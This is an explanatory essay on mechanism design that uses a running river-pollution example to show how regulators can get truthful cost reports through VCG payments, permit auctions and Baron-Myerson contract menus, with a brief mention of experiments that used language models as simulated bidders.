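# Getting truthful private information from self-interested parties: bids, reported costs, verification and AI capability disclosure

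## What does it mean to report one's own sensitivity, and why would anyone lie about it?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested people who know things the rule-writer does not. Governments selling radio spectrum and regulators setting pollution limits both face this problem, because the right decision depends on information held by the companies involved. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the field to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he described an institution as a system in which participants send messages and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to those messages. In 1972 he added the question of whether self-interested participants would want to send true messages.

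### A regulator and four plants

A regulator might have to clean up a river by closing one production line at each of two plants, chosen from four with different owners. Closing a line would cost the four owners $20 million, $35 million, $50 million and $80 million respectively. Each owner knows only their own cost, and the regulator knows none of them. Any two closures would help the river equally, so the regulator would like to close the two lines that cost least to close, for a total of $55 million. The most expensive pair would cost $130 million, and choosing two at random would cost $92.5 million on average.

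The regulator could write to the owners and ask for their costs. Suppose it will close the two lines with the lowest reported costs and pay nothing. The owner whose cost is 20 loses 20 by being honest. Reporting 100 instead carries no penalty and probably shifts the closure to another owner. The other three owners can work this out too, so all the reports come in high, and their order need not match the order of the true costs.

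Compensating owners removes their wish to avoid closure but gives them a different reason to overstate their costs. Suppose the regulator pays each owner of a closed line whatever that owner reported. An honest owner then just breaks even. If the other three are honest, the owner with a cost of 20 can report 49, still be among the two lowest, and gain 29. In practice, the owner has to guess the highest report that will still be among the two lowest. If the owner guesses too high and reports 55, the regulator closes the lines with costs of 35 and 50, for a total loss of 85. Closing the lines with costs of 20 and 35 would have lost only 55.

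Firms may not report truthfully even if the regulator hides how it will use their answers. In a note in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980) suggested that firms that did not know how the regulator would set their taxes might tell the truth for lack of a better plan, but would more likely exaggerate the cost of avoiding pollution. Rasmusen (2003), in *Mechanism Design*, says more bluntly that because the other side can easily lie, the regulator must either give it a reason to be truthful or allow for the lies.

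Pench (2016), restating a result that Evan Kwerel published in 1977, explains that whether a firm gains by overstating or understating its clean-up costs depends on how the regulator will use the report. If the regulator will set each firm an emission limit, a firm gains by overstating its costs, because the regulator then sets it a looser limit. If the regulator will charge a fee per unit of pollution, a firm gains by understating them, because a regulator who believes that clean-up is cheap expects little pollution to remain, concludes that the last unit does little damage, and sets a low fee. Pench proposes hiding the choice between fee and limit until the reports are in. A firm would then need to know a good deal about its rivals' costs even to tell which way to lie, and he suggests that a firm without that knowledge might prudently tell the truth. This is more a guess about cautious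 managers than a result, since in his model a firm that does know its rivals' costs will generally still misreport.

### The terms

A party's *sensitivity* is its marginal cost of complying with a constraint, or how much it loses from each further unit. With one production line as the unit, the four owners' sensitivities are 20, 35, 50 and 80. "Self-reported sensitivity" is not an established term. Economists usually write "private cost" or *type*. Type is broader and covers everything relevant that a party knows about itself and the regulator does not.

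A *report* is what a party says its type is. A *bid* is a report that also commits the party to a price or an obligation. For example, an owner who asks for 49 has made a bid if they must then close for 49, whereas filling in a survey is only a report. A *mechanism* is a rule, announced in advance, that turns reports into decisions and payments. One mechanism is to close the two lowest and pay them nothing, and another is to close the same two and pay them what they asked.

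Write U(r, t) for the profit that a party of true type t expects when it reports r. The mechanism is *incentive compatible* if

U(t, t) ≥ U(r, t) for every true type t and every possible report r,

so that no party gains by misreporting. How strong this is depends on what a party has to assume about everyone else. If the inequality holds whatever the others report, the mechanism is incentive compatible *in dominant strategies*. If it holds only on average, given the party's beliefs about the others' types and provided that the others are honest, economists speak of *Bayesian* incentive compatibility. Pollution control has an example of each degree of strength. Kwerel designed a scheme of tradable licences in which honesty pays a firm that expects honesty from the rest. Dasgupta and colleagues replaced it with taxes, built on ideas of William Vickrey and others, under which honesty is a firm's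 best choice regardless.

The *participation constraint* requires that a party do at least as well inside the mechanism as outside it. A regulator who can order closures may be able to ignore it, but a buyer cannot, nor can a regulator whose firms are free to move abroad. Whether the constraint applies can make a large difference. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites historical work on why English villages decided to enclose fields and drain marshes much earlier than French ones. French villages required unanimity for such projects, which gave every villager a veto, while English villages did not.

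### The revelation principle

Under the rule "pay what they asked", asking for more raises an owner's payment if selected but lowers the chance of selection. Suppose each of the four owners cares only about expected profit and thinks that each of the other three costs is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If all four weigh payment against the chance of selection in the same way, each asks for the expected cost of the plant that would close in their place, given that its cost is higher than their own.

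| True cost | Amount the owner asks for | Chance of selection, as the owner sees it | Profit if selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54 | 90% | 34 |
| 35 | 61 | 72% | 26 |
| 50 | 69 | 50% | 19 |
| 80 | 87 | 10% | 7 |

All four owners overstate their costs, but the regulator still closes the right two lines because the owners all pad by the same formula, which keeps their requests in the same order as their costs. If the owners held different beliefs, the order might change. The regulator pays 115 for closures that cost the owners 55, and the owners keep the difference of 60 because only they know their costs.

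Suppose the regulator instead asks owners to report their true costs, then uses the table to find what an owner with that cost would have requested and treats that as the request. An owner with a cost of 20 who reports 20 has a 90% chance of a profit of 34, worth 30.7 on average. Reporting 35 would raise the payment to 61, but it would lower the chance of selection to 72% and the expected profit to 29.3. The table already gives the inflated request that is best for the owner, so misreporting the cost as well only reduces the expected profit. The same lines close at the same prices as before, but owners now report their true costs.

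This is the *revelation principle*. An equilibrium is a situation in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone. For any outcome the parties reach in an equilibrium of some mechanism, there is a second mechanism in which they report their types directly, honesty is an equilibrium, and the outcome is the same. To prove this, let m(t) be the message that a party of type t sends in the equilibrium of the original mechanism. In the new mechanism, give the report r the outcome that the message m(r) brought in the original. If a party of type t could gain by reporting r, it could have gained in the original mechanism by sending m(r) instead of m(t), so m(t) would not have been its equilibrium message. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) gives the reason: "nobody can gain by lying to himself". Allan Gibbard formulated the first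 version in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it to the Bayesian case later in the decade.

A theorist can search only the direct mechanisms in which participants do best by reporting truthfully, instead of the unlimited number of conceivable auctions, questionnaires and negotiations. If none of these direct mechanisms achieves a result, no other mechanism can. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that direct mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions. The researcher finds the best one on paper and then translates it into something more realistic.

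### What the principle does not promise

Rasmusen concludes that the revelation principle does more to simplify contracts than to improve outcomes. He gives the example of a tax office that cannot catch people who earn $70,000 and claim to earn $50,000. The legislature can apply the principle by rewriting the tax code so that both incomes owe the same tax. Nobody then has a reason to lie, because the tax no longer depends on which of the two incomes they report, and the office collects exactly as much as before.

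When a person's report affects the outcome, honesty can leave them worse off. Myerson gives the example of a sale in which the object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer. Each value is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. A mediator proposes a rule that looks fair: they trade whenever the buyer reports the higher value, at the price halfway between the two reports. If the buyer is honest, a seller whose value is 0 gets 10 or 50 by reporting honestly, or 30 on average. By claiming 80, the seller gets 90 half the time and makes no sale otherwise, for an average of 45, so the rule gives this seller a reason to lie.

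Myerson repairs it by making the claim risky. When exactly one of the two reports being eager to trade, the mediator lets the sale go through with a probability of only 5/6, at a price that gives the eager party a profit of 20. A seller with a value of 0 now expects 33.33 whether they lie or tell the truth, so they gain nothing by lying. However, one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both people does not happen, and no other rule that treats buyer and seller alike and keeps them honest makes trade more likely. The repair is also only Bayesian, meaning that honesty is optimal on average, given what each party believes about the other. If the seller learns that the buyer has admitted to a value of 100, lying brings 66.67 and honesty 50, so the mediator has to keep the reports confidential. Similar losses occur beyond this example. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange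 economy no mechanism that is incentive compatible in dominant strategies and satisfies the participation constraint can guarantee a fully efficient result.

The principle also does not make the mechanism cheaper. The 60 that the plant owners kept is an *information rent*, the profit that the regulator must leave to a party so that it has no reason to lie. The owners keep the same 60 whether they pad their requests or report honestly. A regulator with a budget of 100 could not afford either version.

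Honesty may also be only one equilibrium among several. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions a simple two-sided auction with infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the best attainable result to one with no gains from trade. Palfrey and Srivastava, in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, show that a designer can avoid this problem when each party's valuation depends only on its own information. Their result assumes that nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and this seems a mild assumption about a firm with a lot of money at stake.

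For a regulator, a more serious gap is that the proof assumes the designer keeps its word. Suppose the owner with a cost of 20 reports it honestly and receives 54. The next year, the regulator wants a second, identical line closed at the same plant, remembers the report, and offers 21. An owner who expects this will not report 20. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, treat the general case, in which the designer can commit itself for the current period but not for later ones. Truthful reporting is still possible in their analysis, but the party has to report to a device that may withhold part of the report from the designer. The designer sees only updated probabilities for the party's type, and how much they reveal is part of the design.

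The proof also assumes that every type can make every report. Sometimes a lie is impossible. An owner can hide a spare boiler from an inspector, for example, but cannot show the inspector a boiler that does not exist. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) explains that the principle can fail in such settings. Finding the best mechanism then becomes NP-hard even with only two possible outcomes, meaning that no known method solves the problem quickly in general.

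### Three kinds of private fact

So far, the owners' private information has been what a rule costs them. In the pollution models of Dasgupta and colleagues and of Pench, the regulator lacks only this information, since it can observe each firm's emissions and already knows how much damage they do. Real regulators often know less. They may not know how much harm a party does to others, such as how a production line's discharge affects people who drink from the river downstream. Or they may not know what a party is able to do, such as whether a plant could double the output of its remaining lines after closing one. A company's knowledge of what its AI system can do is private information of this last kind. Nearly everything that follows depends on whether the regulator is asking about a cost, a harm or an ability.

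## How can a bid make the truth the most profitable answer?

Of the three kinds of private fact, a cost is the easiest to get reported honestly, because the regulator can pay the party that bears it. When the regulator paid owners what they asked, they padded their requests because each request set its owner's payment. In 1961 William Vickrey found a way to break this link, by letting an owner's bid decide only whether the line closes and the other owners' bids decide the payment.

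### Paying the third-lowest bid

The four plants in the earlier example have closing costs of $20 million, $35 million, $50 million and $80 million. The regulator announces that it will close the two lines with the lowest bids and pay each of their owners the third-lowest bid. If all four owners bid their costs, the lines with costs of $20 million and $35 million close, and each of their owners receives $50 million.

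The owner with a cost of 35 earns 15 by bidding honestly, and no other bid earns more. Bidding 49 or 1 also earns 15, because the line still closes and the payment is still 50. If the owner bids 51, the regulator closes the lines with costs of 20 and 50 instead, and the owner earns nothing. A bid of 50 creates a tie, and the owner earns either 15 or nothing.

The owner has to bid without knowing the other bids, but does not need to know them. Only the second-lowest of the three rival bids matters, and it acts as a cut-off. If the owner bids below it, the line closes and the owner receives the cut-off amount. If the owner bids above it, the line stays open and the owner neither pays nor receives anything.

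| Cut-off | Honest bid of 35 | Bidding more than 35 | Bidding less than 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Line closes, profit 15 | Profit 15 below the cut-off, 0 above it | Profit 15 |
| 30 | Line stays open, profit 0 | Profit 0 | Profit 0 above the cut-off, loss of 5 below it |

Whatever the cut-off is, bidding the true cost earns the owner at least as much as any other bid, so the mechanism is incentive compatible in dominant strategies. The owner also keeps the full benefit of any saving. If better planning reduced the cost of closing from 35 to 30, the payment would still be 50 and the profit would rise from 15 to 20.

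The regulator pays 100 for closures that cost 55. The remaining 45 is information rent, of which 30 goes to the owner whose cost is 20 and 15 to the owner whose cost is 35. Under "pay what they asked" the rent was 60, but averaged over all the costs the owners thought possible, both rules cost the regulator 120. The averages are equal because each padded request was already the owner's estimate of the cut-off, and the new rule pays the cut-off itself.

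### The general rule

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea in the early 1970s, and economists call the general version the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG. The regulator asks each party what every possible outcome would cost it, then picks the outcome with the lowest total reported cost. It pays party i

p(i) = (lowest total cost to the others if i were absent) − (total cost to the others in the chosen outcome).

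Without the plant whose owner has a cost of 35, the cheapest pair of closures would cost the other owners 20 + 50 = 70. In the chosen outcome the others bear only 20, so this owner receives 70 − 20 = 50, as before.

To see why honesty is best, subtract the party's own cost from this payment. Its profit is

(lowest total cost to the others if i were absent) − (i's true cost + the others' reported costs in the chosen outcome).

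Party i cannot affect the first bracket, which depends only on what the others report, so it wants the second bracket to be as small as possible. The regulator minimises the sum of all reported costs, so if party i reports honestly, the regulator minimises the second bracket. A lie may change the outcome, but it cannot make party i better off.

Ausubel and Milgrom (2004), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, ask why academics like VCG so much and practitioners use it so little. Among its advantages, they note that bidders need not spend money investigating their rivals, and that the regulator can add restrictions, such as a ban on closing two lines in the same town, without invalidating the proof. VCG also does well on cost. Suppose the parties' costs are statistically independent, and the regulator always chooses the cheapest outcome and pays nothing to parties it does not use. Ausubel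 and Milgrom show that any mechanism that meets these conditions costs as much on average as VCG, even if honesty is only a Bayesian equilibrium. A regulator that wants to pay less must therefore sometimes accept closures that are not the cheapest.

### Which selection rules can be honest

A regulator may care more about speed than total cost, or may prefer certain regions. Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, work out which rules for allocating work can still get parties to report honestly when each party's private information is a single number, its cost per unit of work. Let q(c) be the amount of work a party gets if it reports c or, for a line that either closes or stays open, its chance of being chosen. Payments can make honest reporting a party's best choice if and only if q never rises as the reported cost rises.

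Suppose a regulator distrusts very low bids, and would close a line if its owner reported a cost of 40 but not if its owner reported 20. The extra payment for reporting 40 rather than 20 must be at most 20, or an owner with a true cost of 20 would report 40. It must also be at least 40, or an owner with a true cost of 40 would report 20. No payment satisfies both conditions, so this regulator cannot use payments to ensure honest reports.

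If q does fall as the reported cost rises, the payments follow almost automatically. Let t(c) be the payment and π(c) = t(c) − c·q(c) the profit of an honest party with cost c. A party whose cost is slightly higher, by a small amount h, could report c, and would then earn π(c) − h·q(c). Honesty must earn it at least that much. The same argument in the other direction limits how much more it can earn, so as h shrinks, profit must fall at the rate q(c). If a party with the highest possible cost, c_max, earns nothing, then adding up these changes gives

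t(c) = c·q(c) + ∫ q(u) du, with the integral running from c to c_max.

The first term covers the party's cost and the integral is its information rent. For the owner with a cost of 35, q is 1 up to the cut-off of 50 and 0 beyond it, so the integral from 35 to 100 is 15 and the payment is 35 + 15 = 50. The formula also applies to averages. Under "pay what they asked", the owner with a cost of 20 expected a profit of 30.7, which is the area under the curve of that owner's chances of selection from 20 to 100. The rent depends on how likely the regulator is to choose parties with higher costs, so the regulator can reduce it only by choosing them less often.

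The rent can greatly exceed the cost when a job needs many parties at once. Archer and Tardos mention a VCG mechanism for buying a route through a network, which sometimes has to pay many times the route's true cost, and the multiple grows with the number of links. Suppose a route has 100 links, each with a different owner and a cost of 1, and the best alternative route costs 120. If any one owner were absent, the buyer would have to switch to the alternative, which costs 20 more, so VCG pays each owner 1 + 20 = 21. The buyer pays 2,100 in total for a route that costs 100.

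VCG also assumes that the regulator can find the cheapest outcome, which may take too much computation in a large problem. If the regulator uses an approximate answer instead, VCG payments may no longer make honest bids the most profitable. Other payments can still do so, but only if the approximate method satisfies the condition on q. In Archer and Tardos's main example, a planner divides jobs among machines whose speeds only their owners know. The standard approximate methods fail the condition, but Archer and Tardos construct one that satisfies it and produces a schedule at most three times as long as the best possible one.

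### One owner with two plants

Now suppose that the plants with costs of 35 and 50 belong to the same owner. The regulator still closes the two lines with the lowest bids and pays the third-lowest bid for each. If everyone is honest, the owner closes one line for 50 and earns 15. But if the owner withholds the plant with a cost of 50, the remaining bids are 20, 35 and 80. The same two lines close, the price rises to 80, and the owner earns 45. The regulator pays 160 instead of 100.

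Withholding can also cause the wrong plants to close. Suppose the owner instead holds the plants with costs of 20 and 35. If it bids honestly, both close at a price of 50, and it makes a profit of 45. If it withholds the plant with a cost of 35, the plants with costs of 20 and 50 close at a price of 80, and its profit is 60. The owner gains 15, and the total cost of the closures rises from 55 to 70.

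VCG removes the incentive to withhold a plant by already paying the owner what withholding would have gained. Without the owner of the plants with costs of 35 and 50, the regulator would have to close the plants with costs of 20 and 80, so the other owners would bear costs of 100 instead of 20. VCG therefore pays this owner the difference, 80, for closing the cheaper plant. If the owner withholds the second plant, the payment is still 80. Withholding it would help only the owner with a cost of 20, whose payment would rise from 50 to 80.

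The regulator now pays 80 + 50 = 130 for honest bids, which is less than the 160 it would pay if the owner withheld a plant under the single price, but more than the 100 it paid when four separate owners held the plants. The merger itself is also profitable under VCG. The two plants earned 15 between them as separate companies and earn 45 under one owner, although the merger made neither closure any cheaper. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example of the opposite distortion in a sale. Two bidders pay nothing as separate companies but would pay $2 billion after merging, so they would refuse a merger that created $1 billion of value. In both cases VCG makes honesty optimal for the owners who bid, but it also affects whether companies merge before they bid.

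### Reporting a whole cost schedule

Most pollution limits can be made stricter or looser, so a single number does not describe a firm's cost. The regulator needs a schedule of what each further tonne of clean-up would cost. In Kwerel's 1977 scheme, the regulator asks firms for these schedules and uses them to set the number of tradable permits and a subsidy for each permit that a firm holds but does not use.

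Suppose an industry would emit 100 tonnes without regulation. When emissions are E tonnes, removing one more tonne costs the industry 100 − E dollars, and emitting one more does E dollars of damage. The best level is 50 tonnes, where both equal $50. The regulator adds up the firms' reported cost schedules and finds the emissions level where the reported cost of removing one more tonne equals the damage from emitting one more. It issues that many permits and sets the subsidy equal to that damage. If firms are honest, it issues 50 permits with a subsidy of $50, and the market price of a permit is also $50.

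If the firms overstate their costs and report 120 − E, the regulator issues 60 permits and offers $60 for each unused one, so no firm will sell a permit for less. At this price, the firms clean up until they emit only 40 tonnes, and they return the other 20 permits. If they understate their costs and report 80 − E, the regulator issues only 40 permits. The subsidy falls to $40, but the fortieth permit saves its user $60 of clean-up, so firms bid the price up to $60.

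| Reported schedule | Permits issued | Subsidy | Permits used | Market price | Industry's total cost if it buys permits at the market price | Industry's total cost if permits are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − E (true) | 50 | $50 | 50 | $50 | $3,750 | $1,250 |
| 120 − E | 60 | $60 | 40 | $60 | $4,200 | $600 |
| 80 − E | 40 | $40 | 40 | $60 | $4,200 | $1,800 |

Exaggerating costs raises the permit price through the subsidy, and understating them raises it by making permits scarce. A firm that has to buy its permits wants a low price, so it does best to be honest if the others are. Kwerel also noted equilibria in which some firms' lies cancel out others', although it is hard to see how firms could arrange this without knowing the true total.

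The last column shows a serious weakness in Kwerel's scheme. When the regulator gives permits away, firms profit from a high subsidy because they can sell the free permits back to the regulator. By reporting 120 − E, they cut their total cost from $1,250 to $600. By reporting 160 − E, they would get 80 free permits, use 20, sell 60 back at $80 each, and make a profit of $1,600 after paying for the clean-up. Montero explains this problem in the 2006 working paper version of *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (2008), which proposes a replacement for the scheme. Montero proves that in the only equilibrium, firms push the subsidy as high as the regulator allows.

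Auctioning the permits does not necessarily solve this. In an auction with a single price, large buyers can bid for fewer permits than they want in order to lower the price of the rest, and Robert Wilson showed in 1979 that prices can end up far below the competitive level even with many bidders. Firms that expect a low auction price will exaggerate their costs beforehand, buy many permits for little, and sell them back at the high subsidy. Replacing the subsidy with a minimum auction price leads firms to understate their costs instead, in order to lower the minimum. *Citizens' demand for permits and Kwerel's incentive compatible mechanism for pollution control* adds that Kwerel's scheme stops inducing honest reports when citizens buy permits to keep them out of use. The paper recommends a minimum price to fix this, but Montero's objection would presumably still apply if bidders could hold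 the auction price down.

### Making each firm pay for its effect on everyone else

Dasgupta and colleagues had other objections to Kwerel's scheme. It needs a competitive permit market, which requires many firms. It also becomes very cumbersome if a tonne of pollution from one firm does more damage than a tonne from another, because each firm would then need its own permit price, and a black market might follow.

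Their replacement adapts VCG and has no permit market. After the firms report, firm i faces the tax

T(i) = total damage + the other firms' reported clean-up costs − A(i),

where total damage depends on how much firm i actually emits, and A(i) depends only on the other firms' reports. Once firm i adds its own clean-up cost, its bill equals the total cost to society minus an amount it cannot influence. It therefore wants the same outcome as the regulator, whatever the other firms report. The scheme works with two firms as well as with two hundred, and it allows different pollutants to do different amounts of damage.

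Suppose the industry in the example consists of two identical firms. At the best outcome, each emits 25 tonnes and spends $625 on clean-up, and total damage is $1,250. Without the deduction A(i), each firm's tax would be $1,250 + $625 = $1,875, so the two together would pay three times the damage they cause. VCG therefore sets A(i) equal to the lowest possible total of damage and clean-up cost if firm i did not exist, which is $833 here. Each firm then pays $1,042.

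Montero reaches the same payments through an auction, which he considers easier to put into practice than a tax formula that differs for every firm. Each firm submits a schedule of how many permits it would buy at each price. The regulator sets the number of permits where total demand meets the damage from one more tonne, charges that price, and then returns part of the money. With a single firm, it returns the fraction

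α = 1 − D / (marginal damage × number of permits),

where D is total damage. The firm then ends up paying exactly D.

Truthful bidding is the most profitable choice only if the rebate is the right size. Suppose an industry has only one firm. Without a rebate, the firm would understate its demand to lower the price, and buy only 33 permits. With a full rebate, permits would cost nothing, and it would claim to need all 100. With the correct rebate of one half, it does best by bidding truthfully. It buys 50 permits for $2,500 and gets $1,250 back, so its net payment equals the damage it does.

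With several firms, the regulator applies the same formula to each after subtracting the other firms' demand from the supply of permits. Each of the two identical firms buys 25 permits for $1,250 and gets $208 back, so it pays a net $1,042, the same as before. When n identical firms have straight-line schedules like these, each firm's rebate is 1/(4n − 2) of what it paid. That is 10% for three firms, 2.6% for ten, and less than 0.3% for a hundred. In a large industry, then, the regulator charges everyone close to a single price per tonne, and the rebates matter mainly where a few firms dominate.

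Montero's auction removes the weakness that free permits and low auction prices created in Kwerel's scheme. The rebate offsets each firm's gain from lowering the price, and there is no subsidy for a firm to inflate. The auction also works when the total number of permits is fixed in advance, where the tax of Dasgupta and colleagues can fail. Under that tax, if no single report can change the total, each firm can claim that clean-up is free, emit an equal share and pay nothing, even though some firms can clean up much more cheaply than others.

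### Collusion

The proofs for VCG cover only one party lying at a time, but two parties lying together can often gain. In the four-plant example with separate owners, the owner with a cost of 50 could agree to bid 79. The same two lines close, but the regulator pays 158 instead of 100. The owner who lied loses nothing, because that line would have stayed open anyway, and can claim a share of the extra 58.

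Parties that should lose the auction can also conspire to win it. Suppose the regulator can clean up the river either by closing one large plant at a cost of 100 or by closing two small plants that cost 60 each. It should close the large one. But if both small plants bid 0, the regulator closes them instead. VCG pays each of them 100, because removing either one would raise the cost of the cheapest solution, based on the bids, from 0 to 100. The regulator spends 200, and each small plant makes a profit of 40. This is a procurement version of Ausubel and Milgrom's example of two spectrum licences. One owner with two small plants could do the same by registering them under different names. Ausubel and Milgrom show that these failures cannot happen in a sale if every bidder treats the items as substitutes. A single bidder who wants only the complete package is enough to make them possible.

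Under Dasgupta and colleagues' tax, colluding firms would jointly exaggerate their costs, because each firm's deduction A(i) rises with the costs that the others report. Collusion does less harm in Montero's auction, where a cartel profits most by having one member submit the cartel's true total demand while the others submit none. The two firms in the example would then pay $1,250 between them instead of $2,083, but they would still emit the right 50 tonnes. This result holds only if the cartel's members can pay one another and share their true costs. Montero acknowledges that firms could also gain by jointly reducing their demand, which would lead to the wrong level of pollution. He argues that a cartel without side payments could not sustain such a plan, because each member would do better by bidding honestly and the others could not tell that it had.

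### Who pays for honesty

The regulator has to find the 100 it pays the plant owners from outside the mechanism. Vickrey recognized in 1961 that a public agency buying from suppliers and selling to consumers would have to pay out more than it took in to keep both sides honest. In pollution schemes, firms usually pay the regulator instead, and they object to the size of the bill. Dasgupta and colleagues note that a regulator who wants payments to balance exactly must give up making truth-telling a dominant strategy.

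Montero suggests an approximate solution in which the regulator refunds each firm an amount based on what the other firms would have paid in its absence, so that no firm can affect its own refund. With straight-line schedules and three identical firms, the refunds add up to between 60% and 150% of the money collected. With ten firms the range is 90% to 111%, so a regulator that cannot run a deficit could announce that it will refund only nine-tenths of the calculated amount.

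If public money is costly to raise, the regulator may prefer a slightly wrong outcome with a smaller rent. For example, if every dollar of public spending costs the economy $1.30, Montero's formula lowers the single firm's rebate from 50% to 38%, and the firm buys about 45 permits instead of 50. Montero adds that a regulator with some idea of the firm's likely costs could generally do better by designing a menu of contracts around them.

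### Parties that do not know their own costs

VCG requires each party to report the cost of every possible outcome, which some parties have never worked out. A household may know whether it would rather postpone its laundry or turn down its heating, but be unable to put a price on either. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) ask each party only which option it prefers in each of K pairs, chosen to be as informative as possible. They then estimate the party's costs from the answers and apply the VCG rule to the estimates.

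Honesty is then only approximately optimal. With high probability, no party can gain more than a small amount ε by answering strategically, and no honest party loses more than ε by taking part. With N honest parties, the total cost exceeds the lowest possible total by at most about N times ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, ε is proportional to 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. ε grows with the number of features that determine a party's costs.

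These guarantees depend on a model of how people choose. Landolt and colleagues assume that costs are a weighted sum of known features, and that the probability of choosing the worse option depends in a known way on how much worse it is. The model allows for random mistakes but not consistent ones. If a household always underestimates how much it will mind a cold evening, its honest answers produce a wrong estimate that no payment rule can correct.

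Another problem arises when several bidders estimate the same unknown cost. If four contractors bid to remove the same contaminated soil, the one that underestimates the cost most will tend to bid lowest and regret winning. Economists call this the winner's curse. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin in 1986, it hardly affected auctions with three or four bidders but was serious with six or more. Because a bidder should not simply bid its own estimate in such an auction, the proof that honesty is optimal no longer applies.

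### How people bid in the laboratory

In experiments, many people do not bid their true value even when bidding it is their best strategy. In a second-price auction, the usual laboratory version of Vickrey's rule, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The experimenter privately tells each participant what the prize is worth to them, and can then compare that value with their bid. Kagel and Levin reported in 1993 that participants commonly bid more than the prize was worth to them. The only extra auctions a participant wins by overbidding are those in which the price is higher than the prize is worth to them.

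People are more truthful in a clock auction, in which the price changes gradually and bidders decide when to leave. For the four plants, the regulator would start at 100 and lower the price. The owner whose cost is 80 would leave at 80, and the owner whose cost is 50 would leave at 50. The regulator would then close the two remaining lines for 50 each, as under sealed bids. Shengwu Li compared the two formats in 2017, in auctions where participants' values were related to one another, and found that people were less truthful with sealed bids, although the best strategy is the same in both.

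The clock makes the best strategy easier to see. When the price is 60, an owner with a cost of 35 can leave and earn nothing, or stay until the price falls to 35 and do no worse. The owner can see this without predicting what the others will do. With a sealed bid, the owner has to work out that asking for more than 35 would never raise the payment, which takes some reasoning about bids the owner cannot see.

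Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, repeated several of these experiments with language models as bidders. In a typical experiment, three bidders based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models played 15 rounds. They received new private values each round and afterwards saw all the bids and their own profit. The researchers ran more than 1,000 auctions with more than 5,000 simulated bidders for less than $400. Like people, the models came closer to the best strategy with a clock. With sealed bids, however, they tended to bid less than the prize was worth, whereas people tend to bid more. The models are therefore a poor guide to how far human bidders would stray from honesty, and newer models may behave differently.

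People also depart from theory when they pay what they bid. A 1988 survey by James Cox and colleagues of more than 1,500 auctions found that sellers earned more under this rule than in second-price auctions. It suggested that bidders dislike risk and bid higher to avoid losing. Plant owners who also dislike risk would pad their requests less than the theory predicts. Paying them what they ask could then cost the regulator less on average than the rule that makes honesty optimal.

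A company with $15 million at stake can hire an auction expert, so its mistakes are probably smaller than those of a laboratory participant, but it still has to understand and believe the rule. Shah and colleagues tried several ways of explaining the second-price auction to models simulating bidders. Of the explanations that did not give away the best strategy, the most effective was to walk the model through whether changing its bid could raise its profit. When the models were falsely told that bidding half their value was optimal, they bid badly, but they kept trying other bids after the advice failed.

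## How can a regulator get the truth from a single firm?

Under the second-price rule, rival bids set each owner's payment, but a regulator that buys from a monopoly has no rival bids to use. It can instead offer the firm a *menu*, a set of contracts designed so that the firm's preferred contract depends on its costs. By choosing a contract, the firm reports its type, which here means its costs.

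*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) derives the best menu for a regulator that never observes the firm's costs. The regulator cares about consumers and, usually less, about the firm's profit. The menu must ensure that the firm doesn't make a loss or gain by misreporting its costs. *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) reduces the problem to two possible costs, which is enough to show how it works.

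### Making one contract worse

Suppose a regulator buys treated water from a firm that owns the only plant on a river. Each unit costs the firm either $2 million or $4 million to treat. The firm knows which, and the regulator considers the two equally likely. The regulator values q units at 10q − q²/2, in millions of dollars, and puts no weight on the firm's profit.

If the regulator knew the firm's unit cost, it would buy water until the value of one more unit, 10 − q, equalled that cost. It would buy 8 units from a low-cost firm for 16 and get water worth 48, a net gain of 32. It would buy 6 units from a high-cost firm for 24 and get water worth 42, a net gain of 18. Its average net gain would be 25.

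If the regulator offers these two contracts without knowing the cost, a low-cost firm takes the one meant for a high-cost firm. Delivering 8 units for 16 earns it nothing, while delivering 6 units for 24 earns it 12. The regulator has to raise the payment for 8 units to 28 so that choosing honestly also earns the low-cost firm 12. The regulator then keeps 20 from a low-cost firm and 18 from a high-cost firm, for an average of 19.

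The information rent of 12 is the cost difference of 2 per unit multiplied by the 6 units in the high-cost contract. A low-cost firm that pretends to have high costs gains 2 on every unit it sells under that contract, so the regulator can reduce the rent by including fewer units in the high-cost contract.

| Units in the high-cost contract | Payment for them | Payment for 8 units | Regulator keeps if cost is 2 | Regulator keeps if cost is 4 | Average |
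|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 28 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 17.5 | 19.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 26 | 13.5 | 19.75 |

The sixth unit is worth 4.5 and costs a high-cost firm 4. Giving up that unit loses the regulator 0.5 if the firm's cost is high and saves 2 in rent if the cost is low. Giving up the fifth unit loses 1.5 and again saves 2. Giving up the fourth would lose 2.5 to save 2, so the regulator stops cutting at 4 units.

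The best menu therefore pays 24 for 8 units and 16 for 4. A low-cost firm earns 24 − 16 = 8 from the large contract and 16 − 8 = 8 from the small one, so it has no reason to lie and choose the small one. A slightly higher payment for 8 units would break the tie in favor of the large contract. A high-cost firm earns 16 − 16 = 0 from the small contract and would lose 8 on the large one, so it chooses the small one.

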